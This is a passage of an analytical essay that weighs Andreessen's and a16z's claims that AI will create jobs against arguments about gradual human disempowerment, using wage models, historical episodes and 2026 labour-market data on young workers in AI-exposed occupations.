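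Oman is therefore much better evidence for the fear of powerlessness than for the fear of poverty, since its people became far healthier under a sultan they couldn't vote out. Norway is a counterexample to both fears. Drago and Laine cite research showing that countries that were already quite democratic when they discovered oil avoided the political damage, which is encouraging for established democracies that adopt AI. But they add that few countries are governed as well as Norway, and that freedom has declined worldwide for 19 years in a row.

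In some ways AI could be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. Eibl and Hertog think the threat of revolt pushed Gulf rulers to build welfare states, and AI surveillance and drones could remove that threat. But an oil state sells to foreigners who earn their money elsewhere. If most people everywhere lost their wages, AI companies would need other customers. Drago and Laine expect these to be states, other companies and very rich people with expensive goals, such as colonizing Mars.

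### Which of the optimists' claims the reply contests

The two texts address most of Andreessen's claims, but neither answers him directly. Kulveit and colleagues never mention him. Drago and Laine treat the promise of new and better jobs as a popular opinion. The techno-optimist they draw on is Buterin, and they adopt his idea of choosing technologies deliberately.

Writers who fear disempowerment have to contest the claim that employers will always need people for something important. If it is true, people will keep their bargaining power and the rest of these writers' argument fails. Drago and Laine rely on Korinek and Suh's model of falling wages and on guesses by the researcher Matthew Barnett. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Barnett put the chance that wages fall below what a person needs to live on at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125.

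People may get tired of what machines make, which is a better argument for Andreessen's side than pointing to past inventions. Forethought illustrates this with a consumer whose satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human work. If L stays at 1 and each good is priced at what one more unit is worth to the consumer, labor's share of income is 9 percent when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10, because by then more machine-made goods are worth almost nothing. But this requires people to run out of machine-made things they want. Andreessen insists that human wants have no limit, and if AI keeps inventing new products, the consumer may never be satisfied.

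The source of the demand for human work also matters. Drago and Laine accept that most parents will want human teachers, but they doubt that states will pay for schools once educating workers no longer brings in revenue. A job that exists only because the law forbids automation gives its holder little power over the government, which can change the law.

Writers who fear disempowerment can mostly accept that goods will be cheap, since relative disempowerment is a scenario that already includes prosperity. But they dispute that land and energy will stay affordable if people have to bid against AI companies for them. Drago and Laine also note that international tensions have risen at a time of record wealth, so abundance doesn't seem to end competition for power. They think people should worry about any arrangement that keeps them comfortable but gives them no say.

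Drago and Laine can also accept that access to AI will be wide, and they want it to be. But two people with access to the same system are not equally powerful if one can afford to run a million copies. At present, rich people often struggle to turn money into results, because talented people are rare, hard to identify and often committed to their own goals. They expect AI to remove this difficulty. A venture capital firm, for example, could start hundreds of companies run by AI without looking for human founders. Andreessen himself became rich by starting companies and then by investing in other founders.

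Drago and Laine expect human owners to stay in charge of AI for at least some time, and worry mainly that there will be very few of them. Kulveit and colleagues think even the owners will lose control, because a company that lets AI decide will outcompete one that waits for human approval. They dispute Andreessen's promise that people will remain the masters of technology.

Andreessen said that UBI would turn people into zoo animals. Kulveit and colleagues, who share his dislike of dependence, compare people in the worst case to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they can't influence. Andreessen denies that AI will make people dependent, because he expects everyone to have work.

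### Mechanize and the case for a world without wages

Other optimists accept that wages will collapse and welcome full automation anyway. The startup Mechanize announced in April 2025 that it aimed to automate all work, and Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported the angry reaction on social media. In October, its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), addressed the worry about income in *Life after work*. They expect most people to become much richer because they will live on investments and government payments instead of pay. Barnett also produced the wage estimates that Drago and Laine use.

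Barnett and colleagues compare this with the end of child labor, when machines made families rich enough to send their children to school instead of work. They also point to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. In the future they describe, AI would do the migrants' work and all of humanity would live like the citizens.

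Both comparisons are good evidence that people can live well without working, but neither helps much with the question of power. Children depend on their parents, and this usually goes well because parents love them. Qatar's citizens live under a hereditary ruler. Qatar does complicate the bargaining-power argument, since migrants do nearly all the work there and have very little power. One explanation is that employers can easily replace them with other migrants. If so, workers have bargaining power only when they are both useful and hard to replace.

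### Votes, shares and property

Barnett and colleagues trust democracies to share the wealth. In developed countries, public social spending has risen from less than 10 percent of national income in the early 20th century to between 15 and 35 percent in the 21st. Rich people would presumably have stopped this if they controlled politics. Much of the money goes to elderly and disabled people, whom employers and armies mostly don't need. I think this is the best evidence that votes can protect people without economic leverage.

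Pensions aren't conclusive evidence that votes can protect people who don't work, because most voters still work. Those voters support pensions partly because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and governments need their taxes. No country has yet shown that votes alone can protect a population in which hardly anyone works. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to matter less if politicians rely on AI to advise them, write laws and explain what the laws say.

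Barnett and colleagues calculate that if American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. With roughly 265 million adults, that comes to about $40 trillion a year, more than the whole American economy produces now. Everyone's living standard would depend on the government continuing to spend that money on them.

Private property would make people less dependent on the government. A retirement fund of $50,000 that grew tenfold with the economy and then paid 4 percent would provide $20,000 a year, which might buy a great deal if goods were cheap. But a fund of publicly traded shares would miss the growth of AI companies that stayed private. Barnett and colleagues concede that people with almost no assets might starve, though they consider the risk small in rich democracies. For people elsewhere, Drago and Laine fear a global caste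 system based on country of birth, because states would find it hard to extend payments to foreigners.

Property also protects people's income better than it protects their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position. Many of those families stayed rich. Ordinary shareholders would start with much less political power than the landowners had, and they too would need courts and police to enforce their claims.

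### Competition and AI that strengthens individuals

Drago and Laine consider competition between AI suppliers essential. It would keep prices down and stop one company from dictating terms to everyone. They oppose putting AI under a single national project or a global regulator, because they doubt that either would ever give up its power. Kulveit and colleagues see competition as the force that makes firms and states replace people, and they favor regulation and international coordination to limit it. Drago and Laine's policies are therefore much closer to Andreessen's than those of Kulveit and colleagues are.

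Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive for as long as possible, and later AI that answers directly to each user. They compare this with the personal computer, which gave individuals a kind of machine that had mainly helped large organizations. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* compares AI that extends its user's abilities to prosthetic legs, rather than to a chair carried by other people, and thinks it would address disempowerment fairly directly. Another commenter agrees but notes that Kulveit and colleagues do not.

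In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) object that full automation will outcompete tools for workers. A cleaner with a robotic arm can clean one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They argue that societies can delay a technology that offers large and immediate advantages but can't refuse it, and they cite attempts to restrict nuclear weapons and encryption as evidence. Drago replied in *Technocalvinism* that people can still choose which technologies to develop first. Both sides have a commercial interest in their answer. Drago co-founded the startup Workshop Labs, and Mechanize, which published the first essay, ends it by advertising for engineers.

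If Mechanize is right about competition, its confidence in redistribution is harder to defend. Drago and Laine describe how scarce bronze weapons gave power to small warrior elites until cheaper iron let states arm much more of the population, and inequality fell. By the same reasoning, a country that spends its AI income on its citizens might fall behind one that spends it on more AI and weapons. Mechanize could answer that a vastly richer country could support everyone with a small part of its income. That is probably true of food and housing, but people's political power is harder to preserve this way, because letting them review and overrule AI decisions takes time as well as money.

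## 2026: the restatement by Andreessen's firm and the labor data

In a January 2026 interview on Lenny's Podcast, a show for people who build technology products, Andreessen added an argument about population to his case (*Marc Andreessen: The real AI boom hasn't even started yet*, 2026). He argued that birth rates have fallen so far that many countries will lose population over the next century, and he expects governments to admit fewer immigrants. Without AI, he said, "we'd be in a panic right now" about a shrinking economy. He argued that AI and robots are arriving just when countries need them, and that the remaining human workers will be "at a premium, not at a discount".

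The two halves of this argument conflict. If machines can replace the missing workers, a shortage of people doesn't make the remaining workers scarce. They would earn a premium only for work that machines can't do, and whether enough such work will remain is the point in dispute. AI could also displace workers faster than the workforce shrinks. A workforce that halved over a century would shrink by about 0.7 percent a year, so if AI took over 5 percent of jobs in one year, it would offset about seven years of that decline.

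Andreessen also thinks people overestimate how fast work will change. By his figures, American productivity has grown in recent decades at about half the pace of 1940 to 1970 and a third of the pace of 1870 to 1940. If AI tripled current productivity growth, he said, job turnover would only return to its level around 1900, which he describes as a time of great opportunity for the young. He said mass job loss would require productivity to grow 10 to 50 percent a year, far faster than it ever has in any economy.

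That threshold is too high. If output grows by 2 percent a year while unemployment rises from 4 to 20 percent over five years, output per worker would have to grow by just under 6 percent a year, assuming a constant labor force. Andreessen would reply that output would grow faster than 2 percent because cheaper goods raise demand, but that repeats his June 2023 argument. Wages can fall even when productivity grows more slowly than this. In Korinek and Suh's example with a fixed amount of capital, the wage drops by 31 percent as the share of tasks done by machines rises from 30 to 50 percent, while output per worker rises by 16 percent. If that happened over five years, productivity would grow by 3 percent a year.

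If AI transforms everything quickly, Andreessen expects prices to collapse, including those of health care, housing and education, so governments could cheaply support anyone who can't find work. Later in the interview he called doctors, nurses and hospitals cartels that will resist AI, which is one reason he expects slower change. Workers would fare badly if AI spread quickly through offices while hospitals and landlords charged as much as ever.

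Andreessen advises individuals to think about tasks instead of jobs, because a job is a bundle of tasks and usually outlasts any one of them. With AI, a programmer, a designer and a product manager can each do much of the other two's work, so someone who masters all three roles becomes very valuable. But a company may then need one person instead of three, unless it finds three times as much work. Andreessen said the most advanced founders are considering companies in which the founder does everything, while Drago and Laine warn about nearly the same kind of company.

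He became blunter in the spring. In March he said that companies were 75 percent overstaffed and that AI was their "silver bullet excuse" for layoffs (Angelo, 2026, *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce*). In April, according to Common Dreams, he called stories of AI job loss "all fake" and predicted a "massive jobs boom". His point about excuses is plausible, since an executive would rather credit AI than admit hiring too many people. But if firms really keep that many workers they don't need, pay doesn't follow marginal productivity as closely as his 2023 essay assumed. In June he was still arguing that AI will expand human abilities rather than replace them (Malice and Andreessen, 2026, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity*).

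### Farmhands, bookkeepers and travel agents

On May 6, David George, a general partner at a16z, published the firm's fullest restatement, *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* (George, 2026). He repeats the lump-of-labor argument and supports it with examples from economic history.

In the early 20th century, about a third of American workers worked in farming. By 2017 only about 2 percent did, although farm output had almost tripled. The workers moved into factories, stores, offices and hospitals. This is strong evidence that an economy doesn't run out of work when machines take over a large industry. But the change took about a century. Farming lost roughly 0.3 percentage points of total employment a year, slowly enough for many families to leave it when the children chose other work. Tractors also couldn't do the new jobs, such as bookkeeping or teaching, whereas AI is improving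 at many kinds of work at once.

Spreadsheets are a closer comparison because they automated mental work. George writes that the economy lost about 1 million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts, but these totals don't show how many bookkeepers became analysts or how many of the analyst jobs exist because of spreadsheets. People using spreadsheets also still had to decide what to calculate and interpret the results, and AI can do much of that too.

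George takes his example of travel agents from Ernie Tedeschi, an economist at the payments company Stripe. Travel agencies employ about half as many people as in 2000, but their workers' average weekly earnings rose from 87 percent to 99 percent of the overall average by 2025. George concludes that the remaining agents are doing better than ever. He also thinks the others found work elsewhere, because the employed share of the population, adjusted for aging, is about the same as in 2000.

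Together, the two changes mean the industry's total pay has fallen by about 43 percent relative to average earnings. The higher average may not reflect raises. If five agents earn $600 a week and five earn $1,000, the average is $800. If the five lower-paid agents leave, the average rises to $1,000 without anyone earning more. National employment figures make it unlikely that technology left large numbers of people permanently without work, but they don't show what former travel agents now earn.

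George admits in a footnote that demand for some products has a limit, since few households want a third car. But he finds it absurd to think that demand for thinking has reached its limit when robotics, space and biotechnology need so much more of it. He is surely right about that, but demand for human thinking could fall even if total demand for thinking grew tenfold, if AI did the additional work and some of the existing work.

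### Forty years of stagnant wages in Britain

George's examples start around 1900 and leave out a period that is much less favorable to his case. Between about 1790 and 1830, output per worker in Britain grew rapidly while real wages stagnated. Historians call this Engels' Pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, draws on the economic historian Robert Allen's account of the period. Power looms displaced hand weavers, children worked in factories to support their parents, and cholera spread.

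Workers eventually found jobs in the mechanized factories, so the episode supports George's view that new work appears. But it counts against Andreessen's claim that competition between employers makes wages rise with productivity. Someone who started work at 15 in 1790 was 55 when the stagnation ended. Machines may not have been the only cause, since Britain was at war with France for more than half of those years and its population was growing fast.

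Irwin and colleagues blame the weavers' lack of bargaining power. They follow Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson, who argue that technology brings broad prosperity only if it raises workers' marginal productivity and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. On this account, losing bargaining power can keep people poor even when they have jobs.

### What firms report

George also argues from current data. *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the main studies he cites. In four surveys used by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, more than 90 percent of firms estimated that AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years. The Census Bureau found modest changes, split almost equally between increases and decreases. In April 2026 the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, described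 the labor market as generally stable. A working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research found no meaningful change in total employment.

Several institutions found much the same thing, which is reassuring, but their percentages count firms rather than workers. If the few firms that reported an effect are large, they could employ a big share of the workforce. Similarly, an equal split between firms reporting increases and decreases doesn't show how many jobs each involved. Freelancers, such as the illustrators who lost work to image generators, don't appear in any firm's headcount.

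George's account of electrification shows how little an early survey can reveal. Around 1900, about one American factory in twenty ran its machines on electricity, but by 1930 electricity supplied almost 80 percent of manufacturing power. A survey of factory owners in 1900 would have found that electricity had changed employment almost nowhere. The later effects of AI may support George's argument, as those of electricity did, but no one could have known that from the early survey answers.

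### Young workers in exposed occupations

George acknowledges one exception to the pattern of no change. Researchers at Stanford, the Dallas Fed and the Census Bureau found that entry-level jobs have become harder to find in occupations with high AI exposure, where AI can do or help with many of the tasks. He answers that these researchers also found growth in entry-level jobs where AI assists people, and that unemployment among young software engineers has since returned to its trend.

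The Stanford study's findings have become more worrying since he wrote. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month, with occupations sorted into five groups by AI exposure. The August revision compares employment in June 2026 with employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

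| Group | Approximate change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 35 to 40 | +11% |
| Ages 22 to 25 | −2% |
| Ages 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |

The main result comes from the last two rows. If young people's employment in the exposed occupations had also grown by 10 percent, it would be 110 for every 100 in 2022. It is 89, or 19 percent lower. The 16 percent decline in the version available to George came from a different method, which adjusted for changes at each firm. By the new measure, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent 11 months later.

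Firms produced most of this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. The declines are in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. As George says, employment is flat or rising where people mainly use AI to help with their work. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, possibly because AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from practice. So far, base pay has changed much less than employment.

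Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But it remains when they exclude technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed occupations in the United States and Britain. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody has shown how much.

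Total employment can easily stay stable despite a gap of this size. If young people in exposed occupations made up 3 percent of the workforce, a 19 percent shortfall would equal about 0.6 percent of all jobs.

George also concedes there will be "painful transitions" and says a16z supports retraining to ease them. Retraining is sensible, but a retrained worker usually has to start again near the entry level, where hiring has weakened in occupations exposed to AI.

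### Unemployment and job postings, July to October

In July, Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, reached a conclusion close to George's. He found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, than among other workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, contrasts this with a May 2025 warning by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The rate in June 2026 was 4.2 percent, and McCrory doesn't expect AI to raise it noticeably within the following year. Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, so it could still come true, but the unemployment figures don't support it so far.

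McCrory's result doesn't contradict the Stanford study. American government statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer.

Brynjolfsson is fairly optimistic about the total number of jobs. In an August interview with The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), he saw no sign of economy-wide job destruction and predicted an unremarkable unemployment rate in 2030. But he also called AI's effects on entry-level jobs "real, persistent and widening", and warned that companies that stop hiring beginners will lack experienced people later.

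In a16z's newsletter on October 30, *Charts of the Week* (Sternstein, 2026) reported that companies had announced fewer AI-related layoffs in August and September than in any other month of the year. Over the previous year, postings on the job site Indeed had risen by about 30 percent for engineers, 26 percent for software engineers and 13 percent for manufacturing. Sternstein attributes the rising demand to "AI (or something else)"; the figures cannot establish whether AI was the cause.

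The growth in software postings supports Andreessen's side, since software development is one of the occupations people most expected AI to shrink. But the totals don't separate jobs for beginners from jobs for experts, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that AI may lead employers to advertise jobs they are less serious about filling. The layoff count is weaker evidence. If companies use AI as an excuse for layoffs, as Andreessen believes, the count partly measures how common that excuse is. It also leaves out people firms never hired.

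Some of the new demand comes from building AI rather than using it. George thinks data center construction has made AI a net creator of jobs "for now", and he expects the resulting demand for skilled trades to last at least until the end of the decade.

### What the data can test

All of this evidence concerns the AI that companies had adopted by 2026. It is strong evidence against the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment, but it can't show what would happen if AI could do nearly all work. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought AI might be able to do that before 2028.

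A healthy labor market at this stage is also consistent with Korinek and Suh's model, in which wages can rise for a long time before they fall. AI was still far from replacing whole jobs in the spring. According to Lichtenberg, the best systems in March met a human standard on only 2.5 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on long freelance assignments. But on a test of shorter tasks, expert judges preferred the newest models' work 83 percent of the time.

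McCrory points out that no occupation in the Labor Department's database has all of its tasks handled by Claude. That matters because, as Amodei explained in May, if AI does 90 percent of a job, people can spend all their time on the remaining 10 percent and get ten times as much done. But customers then have to buy ten times as much to keep everyone employed. If AI does a fraction *a* of the work, output has to grow by a factor of 1/(1−*a*), which is a hundredfold at 99 percent. At 100 percent, no amount of growth is enough. We can therefore infer little about AI that does all of a job from experience with AI that does half of it.

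The most useful data would come from occupations where AI can already do almost every task. If employment and pay there held up as AI took over the remaining tasks, that would be strong support for Andreessen's argument. If pay fell while output kept growing, the evidence would favor Korinek and Suh. Economists could also track how much of the new kinds of work goes to people, and how long they keep it, because Andreessen relies on that work to replace the old jobs.

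### Jobs and lost power

George mentions the fear of a "permanent underclass" in his opening lines but answers it with evidence about employment. He doesn't discuss what would make governments or companies listen to people whose work they no longer needed, which is the main worry of the writers on gradual disempowerment.

Evidence about jobs answers part of that worry, because people whom employers need keep some bargaining power. But a job may not be enough. In his reply to concerns about inequality, George expects people who become fantastically wealthy from AI to create jobs by spending their money on new services. The people providing those services would have an income, but they might have very little leverage if they competed with one another for a few rich customers.

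If many people can't find work at all, Andreessen proposes a safety net that falling prices would make cheap, although he rejected UBI in 2023. Lower prices would make it easier for a government to keep supporting these people, and perhaps less tempting to stop, but those people would still depend on the government's willingness to pay.
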